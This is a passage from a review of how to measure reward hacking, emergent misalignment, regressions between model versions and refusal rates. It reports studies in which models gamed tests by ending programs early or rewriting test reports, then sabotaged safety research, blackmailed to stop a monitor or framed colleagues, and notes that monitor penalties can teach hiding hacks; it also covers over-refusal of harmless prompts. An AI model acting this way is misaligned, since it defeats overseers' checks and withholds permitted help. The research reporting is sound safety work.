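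Fu and colleagues compared reward with answer quality more systematically. They trained models from four base models with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another language model judged how often the new answers were better than those from before this training (the win rate). For Gemma2-9B, a Google model, the reward kept rising between about steps 1,500 and 2,500, although the model was already hacking it. After about step 2,600, the reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B followed a similar pattern, but Gemma2-2B declined gradually and Qwen3-4B showed no clear hacking. When Fu and colleagues read the answers, they found meaningless strings of impressive technical terms, long-winded passages, and text that was on topic but didn't answer the question.

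They argue that the reward curve can still be useful if developers limit the rewards used for training. Very high scores were the least reliable guide to quality, so they passed the scores through a sigmoid, which levels off at high values. The win rate then stayed high around the point where the reward curve flattened, and they suggest using that point as a signal to stop training. The method worked for several models but still allowed some reward hacking when they trained Llama with GRPO.

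### What developers can record besides the mean

The most direct addition to a reward curve is a measure of the task that is not used in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends reporting this measure separately from the proxy. In one example, a developer revised a model's instructions rather than its weights, which led the model to adopt the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's approval rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

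Many rewards are sums of several components, which developers can plot separately. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to assess answers by writing critiques. It earned one reward for reaching the right verdict and another for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the similarity reward rose implausibly while the verdict reward fell, because the model was repeating identical critiques. Plotting only the sum could have hidden these opposite changes. Adding a component can also change which answers score best. OpenAI took this risk when it added a reward based on user feedback for its GPT-4o update.

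Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward rises and test results fall, Verma advises first checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour. Verma suggests making the other components depend on correctness, so that a wrong answer can't get much reward by looking good.

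Plotting reward components separately reveals an exploit only if the exploit raises one component and lowers another. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the exploit raised the test component itself, so separate curves for compiling and passing the tests would not have revealed it, and they needed labels for individual answers.

Even the total share of hacks can hide a shift from one kind of hack to another. In one of Deng and colleagues' settings, the prompt showed a few example tests. Early in training, the common hacks were faulty programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant. A developer who tracked only the most common hack at the start would have missed the one that later replaced it.

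The spread of the rewards can also help if developers separate the variation between prompts from the variation among answers to the same prompt. The overall standard deviation adds nothing to the mean when every program scores either 0.5 or 3.5. If a share p pass, it is 3√(p(1 − p)), and the mean already determines p. When half of all answers pass, for example, the model may solve half of the problems every time, or each problem half of the time. The mean and the overall standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the first has variation only between prompts and the second only among answers to the same prompt.

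A model that solves problems honestly should pass more easy ones than hard ones, whereas an exploit that disables the tests works equally well on both. If the pass rate on hard problems suddenly catches up with the rate on easy ones, developers have a reason to read the model's answers to the hard problems, even before anyone has labelled them. This check would miss an exploit that works on only one kind of problem, and it could raise a false alarm if the model really has improved.

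### Exploits that nobody has labelled

Wu and Tang chose to study overwritten tests partly because they could recognise them unambiguously. Labelling is harder even in Deng and colleagues' similar setting, where some answers solved the problem correctly but also supplied tests that would accept a wrong solution. The researchers counted these answers as hacks. A different definition of a hack would produce a different curve from the same answers.

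An exploit that nobody anticipated has no label. Tests hidden from the model can expose programs that don't work, but many conversations have no such check, and a reward model may score an unfamiliar trick as a good answer. Missing an exploit can also have consequences beyond the task, since some models that learned to hack rewards later misbehaved in other settings.

Wu and Tang tried two detectors that don't require a description of the exploit. One was another language model, asked only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluation. The other used a pattern in the trained model's internal activity that distinguished sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing a task properly. None of the sentences were about programming. Reducing the rewards of suspicious answers cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 31.6% with the language model and to 24.9% with the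 better version of the internal method. However, Deng and colleagues warn that penalising answers flagged by a monitor can teach a model to hide its hacking from that monitor. Wu and Tang could measure how well their detectors worked only because they already knew how to recognise the exploit, so their results don't show how many unfamiliar exploits the detectors would miss.

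## Training experiments in which misaligned behaviour appears

A model that learns a narrow fault, such as cheating on one task, may then behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most report it as a single misalignment rate averaged over a handful of questions or tests, which can hide abrupt changes in behaviour.

The first experiments, published in February 2025, used fine-tuning. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world,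 while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the users had explicitly asked for it.

The figure of 20% depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and compared the alignment scores of models trained on insecure and secure code, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower when asked for its one wish, but only 2 points lower when a user complained about her husband. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

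### Chat tests and agentic tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also lead to emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarise the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before any test could run, and another changed the test report to "passed". The team then ran six tests of misalignment and averaged the results into a "malign generalisation score".

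Models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic then gave such models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just answering a question.

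A pooled score would have obscured this difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of trials on both kinds of test, and safety training lowers the rate to 0% on chat tests and 21% on agentic ones. If the two kinds count equally, the average falls from 30% to 10.5%. If chat tests make up 80% of the trials, it falls to 4.2%. A developer who saw only that average might conclude that the model was nearly safe and let it act on its own, even though training had removed less than a third of its misalignment on agentic tests. This example uses the worst case that Anthropic found, in which 70% of the misalignment remained, so the gap was smaller on other agentic tests.

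Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, 25% of answers were misaligned. The researchers suggest that training on bad examples changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in contexts that resemble those examples. Ordinary chat training may then reverse mainly the general changes.

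With that instruction, the average rate of misaligned answers over the eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on some individual questions, the rate stayed low until the share passed a threshold and then jumped, or it peaked and then fell. For example, when a user offered to fulfil one wish, models trained on more insecure code sometimes gave fewer misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at three of the mixes, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These results compare separately trained models, so they do not show how quickly behaviour changes within one training run.

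### Reproductions with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was mostly low and differed from test to test. The researchers dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, one because the judge (another language model) had counted evasive answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and the other because it required decoding a cipher, which most open models could not do.

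Two of the remaining tests consist of questions. In the other two, the model can act. It can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, or falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking financial rules in order to gain influence. Here are four of the runs:

| Model and source of the cheats | Average | Betley and colleagues' questions | Other alignment questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
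|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |

The first two models have almost the same average, but one mostly framed colleagues and the other mostly disrupted the monitor. The third run's average of 12.8% is far from its rate on any single test and lower than the mean of its four rates, about 19%. The published averages match the sum of the four rates divided by six, as if the model had scored zero on both dropped tests. Golechha and colleagues call the average "not ideal" unless misalignment increases on every test.

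The rates are also uncertain. With 100 trials, a measured rate of 18% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. Golechha and colleagues ran only two seeds per model in the experiments with documents. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment when trained the same way with the cheats disabled, so even the increase in the run that reached 65% on one test was not clearly significant. For all but one run, they report results only from a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so those results can't show how suddenly the misalignment appeared.

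Jose and Stastny (2026) measured misalignment throughout training in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could reliably pass them. They ran each condition five times. Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. In a second set of runs, the model first read documents that presented cheating as acceptable, and misalignment levelled off once nearly all the model's answers were cheating. Jose and Stastny attribute the levelling off to GRPO, which barely changes the weights once all answers to a prompt earn the same reward.

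Their curves average over several runs. Cheating may have begun at different steps in those runs, so misalignment may have risen faster in individual runs than the curves show. The rate of cheating also does not determine the rate of misalignment. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues did not see a clear benefit from this approach in their own runs.

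*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions could differ substantially in which kinds of misaligned behaviour had increased. The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested each model on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using about 400 items for each. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also compared models only before and after fine-tuning.

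### Misalignment and recovery in Qwen2.5-14B

Some researchers have reported that misalignment appears abruptly during fine-tuning and that a little good data reverses it almost at once. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested both claims by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They used 6,000 questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. They trained some models on risky, then safe, then risky advice, and started others on safe advice.

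To measure misalignment, Rao and colleagues asked eight harmless questions and sampled 50 answers to each. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition is meant to exclude nonsense, which a model may produce simply because training has damaged it.

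The misalignment rate rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began. When training switched to safe advice, the rate dropped within five steps (40 examples). In some runs, a second round of risky advice then had little effect, as if the brief correction had made the model resistant.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two kinds similar in length, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have responded partly to the length of the answers rather than the quality of the advice. An evaluator who saw only the drop in the misalignment rate could easily have mistaken it for a lasting repair.

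Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of the change. They explain that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions, while the model still treats harmful requests much as before. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o support this explanation. The model trained on insecure code refused 98.1% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 99.0% for the model trained on secure code. But on a test of deception, the insecure-code model's accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure-code model. A developer who monitored only refusals of harmful requests would have missed nearly all of the change.

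Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change inside the model. They describe an earlier study by Turner and colleagues that found a sharp transition in the weights added during fine-tuning. To look for the same transition, they compared the direction from the weights at a given step to the weights five steps earlier with the direction to the weights five steps later. The cosine similarity between these directions is −1 if training moves the weights in a straight line and +1 if the weights turn back on themselves. The similarity spiked around step 200 in the first phase of training, but not in later phases, and the spike did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate.

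Rao and colleagues failed to reproduce the earlier finding in one model on one kind of data, and they may have tested the model's behaviour too rarely for a close comparison. They saved the weights every five steps but say that they tested "every 25th checkpoint". Taken literally, that means one test every 125 steps, in phases of about 700 steps, although they also report a result from step 5 of the recovery.

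### Whether the onset is abrupt

A threshold of 30 can make a steady decline look sudden, much as exact match does for capabilities. Suppose the scores for a question are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their mean falls from 60 to 20 in steps of 10. The share of answers counted as misaligned then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The threshold can also change the apparent size of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a method that reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a threshold of 20, but by 6.7 points with a threshold of 40. At least 96% of the 75 runs improved at every threshold.

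Schreiber and Goldstein likewise classified the same fine-tuned models as misaligned whether they used the mean score or the share of scores below the threshold, in all 23 cases. But counting only the answers below the threshold misses part of the change. In their GPT-4o experiment, the mean score on the eight questions was 11.7 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and 7.5% of answers scored below 30. Even if all of those answers had scored zero, they would explain only about seven points of the difference. The rest must come from answers that got worse but still scored at least 30.

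With only eight questions, each contributes an eighth of the average, so a jump from 0% to 80% in one question's misalignment rate raises the average by ten points. If the rates on all eight jumped at different training steps, the average would appear to climb gradually. The shape of the average therefore doesn't show how behaviour changed on individual questions. Sampling more answers to the same questions would reduce the noise in each rate but would not make the questions more representative.

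Betley and colleagues' own training records do not depend on the threshold and have more closely spaced checkpoints. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code, using five seeds, and tested it every ten steps. They judged sampled answers and also measured the log-probability that the model assigned to misaligned choices, which can change before any misaligned answer appears. This log-probability changed rapidly at first in both groups. After about step 40 the groups diverged, and it kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code. This looks more like a gradual increase that starts late than a jump, at least in the average.

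Schreiber and Goldstein found a sharper change in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They tested the model on 240 unfinished sentences at checkpoints a few steps apart and used the mean score, so a threshold can't explain the result. In one run, the difference between the models trained on insecure and secure code stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew quickly. By then the model had learned 93% of the intended task, as measured by how insecure its code had become. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early, whereas Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own runs that this would not be a simple fix.

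Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the difference is not statistically significant. A small increase in misalignment could therefore go undetected, and the onset might appear earlier in a larger test. The timing also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Only two of the 12 open models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. A developer therefore can't use the onset in one run to choose a safe stopping point for the next.

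The same change in behaviour can also look gradual or abrupt depending on the horizontal axis. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted alignment scores against training loss instead of training steps. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations and large differences between questions. In some runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment that increased gradually with falling loss could still appear within a few training steps.

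These results suggest that misaligned behaviour often starts to rise after the model has learned most of the narrow task, and that the rise is steep in some runs. They do not establish that a model switches from aligned to misaligned in a single step. Testing that would require closely spaced checkpoints and separate results for every question and seed.

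## Paired comparisons: answers gained and lost between two versions

People outside the company that trained a model rarely have its checkpoints. They usually have an old version and a new one, but they can learn more than two average scores tell them by giving both versions the same items and recording which answers changed. Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one 85. The paired results could look like this:

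| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 70 questions that both versions answer correctly add the same amount to both scores, so the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, or 15 − 10 = 5 points. The same two scores could also result from 5 gains and no losses, or from 20 gains and 15 losses, so the scores alone do not show how many answers were gained or lost.

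Each of the 10 losses is a negative flip, an item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Researchers define the negative flip rate either as a share of all items, here 10 of 100 or 10%, or as a share of the items that the old version got right, here 10 of 80 or 12.5%. The two rates differ more when the old version is weak. If it had got only 20 items right and the new version lost 10 of them, the rates would be 10% and 50%. A company whose product relies on the old version's correct answers needs the second rate.

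### Negative flips in image classifiers and language models

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the percentage of images that became negative flips when one photo-classifying network replaced another. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced about 3% negative flips. They also compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which means about 5.2% negative flips if gains and losses were equal. By that estimate, switching between two equally accurate networks lost more correct answers than upgrading from AlexNet did, probably because AlexNet had fewer correct answers to lose and had got mostly easy images right.

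To make such rates comparable, Yan and colleagues divide them by the rate one would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate).

In the example of 100 questions, the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%, so the relative rate is 10/12, or 83%. This means the new version is only slightly more reliable on questions the old version answered correctly than on questions in general. For two training runs of a smaller image network, the relative rate was 30%.

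Many negative flips are avoidable. Yan and colleagues trained the new copy of the smaller network to imitate the old copy's outputs, especially on images that the old copy had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of the images, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models adapted to particular tasks, and cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also counted questions to which the two versions gave different wrong answers, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

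For open-ended answers, a judge has to decide which version's answer is better. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's answers before and after training on human preferences. In one experiment with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 Turbo judged 26.5% of the answers to be worse than before. In one example of over-refusal, the original model gave a list when asked about the toughest questions in the world, while the trained model avoided a direct answer.

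### Predicting which answers an update will break

If developers knew which answers an update would break, they could send those requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

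One possible warning sign of a negative flip is low confidence, meaning that the new version gives its own answer a low probability. Other signs compare the two versions, for instance by how much more probability the new version gives its answer than the old version gives that same answer. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a random negative flip above a random answer that had stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Comparisons between versions more often improved predictions for harder mathematics and programming, but no sign was best for every task or every update.

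Negative flips were not limited to the questions that were hardest for the old version. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the old version's low confidence identified them fairly well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 in the five updates between models of comparable ability. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the scores were lower, from 0.44 to 0.64.

All these scores depend on knowing which questions the old version answered correctly, which is rarely known for live requests. Without that knowledge, the score for the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This can repair negative flips, but it loses answers that only the new version gets right. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems.

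### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

In these comparisons, each version had one attempt at each item. Researchers who study reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often allow many attempts and count a problem as solvable if at least one succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The problem therefore contributes

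1 − (1 − p)^k

to the expected pass@k, which is the average of this quantity over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Wang and colleagues, in the study of invented algebraic systems described earlier, point out that reinforcement learning can push the success rates of different problems towards opposite extremes. Here is an invented benchmark with two problems:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
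|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 64% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@1 rises because the 50-point gain on problem A outweighs the 2-point loss on problem B. Given 256 attempts, the model could already solve problem A almost every time, so improving on it adds almost nothing to pass@256, and losing problem B halves that score.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found the same crossing in a small reasoning model, ProRL, on puzzles about counting legs. With one attempt per puzzle, ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles and the model it was trained from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, ProRL solved 30% and the original model solved 40%.

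### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Wu and colleagues also filled in the paired table for a later version of ProRL, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The original model and ProRL both solved 2,388 problems, neither solved 793, only the original solved 175, and only ProRL solved 48. All eight models they compared with their predecessors lost more problems than they gained, though some by only a few.

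Allowing many attempts per problem also magnifies checking errors. If a checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, a model that never solves a problem still has an 87% chance of appearing to solve it in 2,048 attempts. Pass@1 is less sensitive to rare checking errors, but reward hacking can inflate it.

Training does not always cause a net loss of solved problems. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, starting from the same model and the same set of problems. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 (40.8% against 36.0%). With 256 attempts per problem, however, it gained 12 problems and lost 34, while fine-tuning gained 28 and lost 18.

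Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check to reward answers, and typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, so pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. But it also makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

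They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. From the fifth pass to the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. To test their explanation, they repeated the training but let the model learn only from problems it answered correctly a particular number of times out of eight. Learning only from problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas learning from problems with more correct answers tended to lower it. They report a single run of each method, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

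Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found a larger loss on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning and gave each checkpoint 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The model had solved 91 puzzles at step 50. By step 275 it had lost 33 of them and gained none. The 33 stayed unsolved even with up to 2,048 attempts, while the model solved all 33 comparison puzzles within 64 attempts.

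At step 275, the model's attempts at the lost puzzles contained no answer that the checking program could read, so the model lost these puzzles partly because it failed to produce an answer in the right form. It could still finish some solutions when given the first step. When Zhou and Li inserted the first number and operation of a valid solution into its failed attempts, 17.6% of the continuations reached a correct solution with that opening. Choosing the remaining steps at random would have succeeded about 4.4% of the time.

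Wang and colleagues report the opposite result. They trained their models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that the original models had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which they define as a success rate of at least 12.5%. They explain that the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts, so it will usually fail all 128. At 70% per step, it succeeds in 0.7⁵ = 17% of attempts.

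The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues chose tasks where training directly improved the model's performance on each part, and many previously unsolved tasks became solvable as a result. On Countdown, however, training narrowed the range of openings the model tried.

### How many flips are noise

Random sampling produces some flips even between two runs of the same model. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs produce a negative flip with probability p(1 − p) and a gain with the same probability. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and answers the other 40 correctly half of the time. Its expected accuracy is 80%, and a second run would produce about 40 × 0.25 = 10 negative flips, as many as in the table at the start of this section. A model that always gets the same 80 questions right has the same accuracy but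 would produce no flips. Evaluators therefore can't use accuracy to work out how many flips come from sampling, and have to run the old version twice.

Sampling several answers to each question also helps separate real changes from noise, as in Cacioli's comparison of two Llama models. Sheng and Lu avoided sampling noise by always taking the most probable next token, but this doesn't remove differences that arise from retraining. Yan and colleagues' two copies of ResNet-152 had no sampling noise either, and still gave different answers for a tenth of the images.

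Making many attempts at each problem doesn't remove the noise, because a rare correct answer may appear in one batch of 256 answers and not in the next. Yuan and colleagues calculated how often this would happen by chance. If the model hasn't changed and two batches contain c correct answers to a problem in total, the probability that all of them are in the first batch is about (1/2)^c, which is 50% for one correct answer and 3% for five.

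On three benchmarks, the original model had solved 711 problems and failed 265. By the end of training, the model had lost 152 of the 711 and gained 38 of the 265. Luck could explain many of the 61 losses where the original model had found only one correct answer, but luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were four times as many losses. The imbalance was greater among problems with at least five correct answers from one version and none from the other, with 32 losses and 3 gains. Significance tests for paired results are based on this kind of imbalance.

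By this standard, chance cannot explain the 33 losses and no gains on Countdown. Another of Wu and colleagues' findings is less certain. On one set of language puzzles, a model solved 12 problems before training and 12 after, so its score stayed at 24.0%, but only 10 of the problems were the same. The unchanged score hides two gains and two losses, but two runs of the same model might also differ by that much.

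### When the answers disappeared

Comparing two versions can show that answers changed, but checkpoints between them are needed to tell whether the change was abrupt. Zhou and Li tested every 25 steps. Of the 91 puzzles solved at step 50, the number that the model could still solve fell to 80, 75, 73, 69, 63, 62 and 58 at the next seven checkpoints, and then stayed at 58. The total declined over 175 steps, but the model may still have lost the ability to solve each puzzle suddenly, since sudden losses at different steps would produce the same totals.

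The change in behaviour on each lost puzzle may also have been small. At step 50, the model solved these 33 puzzles in only 2.7% of attempts on average, so losing them is a large change in pass@256 but a small one in the success rate. Pass@256 can make a gradual decline look abrupt, much as exact match can make a gradual improvement look abrupt. When a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts solves it falls from 92% to 23%.

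Wu and colleagues followed another small model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning and tested it every 30 steps on 675 olympiad problems. At each checkpoint up to step 120, the model had lost 22 to 24 problems and gained 10 to 16. These numbers were fairly stable, and the changes could be largely noise. The losses then grew to 61 by step 300, while the gains shrank to 5. On a set of 30 competition problems, a net loss of only three problems lowered the score from 73.3% to 63.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints.

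Intermediate checkpoints can also reveal gains that later disappear. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model solved 70 of the 265 initially unsolved problems after the second pass through the training data, but only 38 after the last. Across the six checkpoints they tested, it solved 134 of the 265 at least once. Some of these were lucky single successes, but the model answered 64 problems correctly at least twice at the same checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed most of the temporary gains.

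## Refusal rates and safety scores broken down by category

Refusals are harder to score than answers to problems with a correct solution, because declining is right for some requests and wrong for others, and people disagree about many in between. A refusal rate shows how often a model declines, but evaluators need separate results for different kinds of request to tell whether it declines the right ones.

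### What a refusal benchmark measures

A refusal benchmark consists of a set of prompts, a judge that labels each answer as a refusal or not, and a rule for turning the labels into a score, usually the share of refusals. The judge is nearly always another language model, because people would take too long to read all the answers.

On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones has the same 50% refusal rate as a model that refuses half of each. Many benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by including only harmful prompts, but then a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

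Researchers therefore built separate benchmarks for over-refusal, which contain only harmless prompts, so every refusal counts as a mistake. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but contain words or phrases typical of unsafe ones. OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, tested 32 models from eight families and found that the safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Models therefore seem to differ partly in how readily they refuse anything that looks sensitive, so a model with a higher refusal rate may not be better at recognising danger.

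A model's measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. Someone who compares an old model's rate on one benchmark with a new model's rate on another could therefore see a jump of 45 points without any change in behaviour.

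### Benchmarks with balanced categories

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets by topic and found more than three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. Fraud therefore has more than three times the weight of self-harm in an average over all these prompts.

One refusal benchmark has 44 categories with ten prompts each. This keeps any one topic from dominating the average, but it also means that each category contributes only 1/44 of the overall score. If a model that had refused every self-harm request began to fulfil all of them, its refusal rate for that category would fall from 100% to zero, but its overall rate would fall by only 2.3 percentage points. Smaller changes within a category are harder to detect, because with ten prompts a single answer moves the category's rate by ten points.

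Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that helps with it, even if the answer begins with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins with "Sure" but provides nothing useful counts as a refusal. They collected more than 7,000 human judgements to test how well automated judges apply this rule, and found that a small model trained for the purpose agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about the same rate as for much larger models. At 80% agreement, about two of the ten labels in a category would differ from a person's. Some of these errors cancel out in the overall average, but they can easily distort the result for one category.

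The benchmark's results can also be broken down by wording. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, simple ciphers and translations into languages such as Tamil and French. They found that models were inconsistent in less common languages and dialects. Since the requests stay the same, a difference in refusals between French and Tamil can't come from a different mix of topics.

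The models tested in 2024 are long out of date, but the results still illustrate why refusal rates should be reported by category. Only one of more than 50 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistently refused to give legal advice, whereas nearly all refused most requests related to harassment. Some companies want a model that gives legal advice, and others consider it too risky. Each company can ignore the categories it would permit if it has results by category, but not if it has only an overall rate.

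The AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark divides safety risks more finely. It has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each of 314 risk categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A regulator can look up the results for the categories that a particular rule covers. But these categories may not match the distinctions that a model has learned, so an abrupt change in its behaviour could still appear as small changes in many categories' scores.

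### Matched prompts

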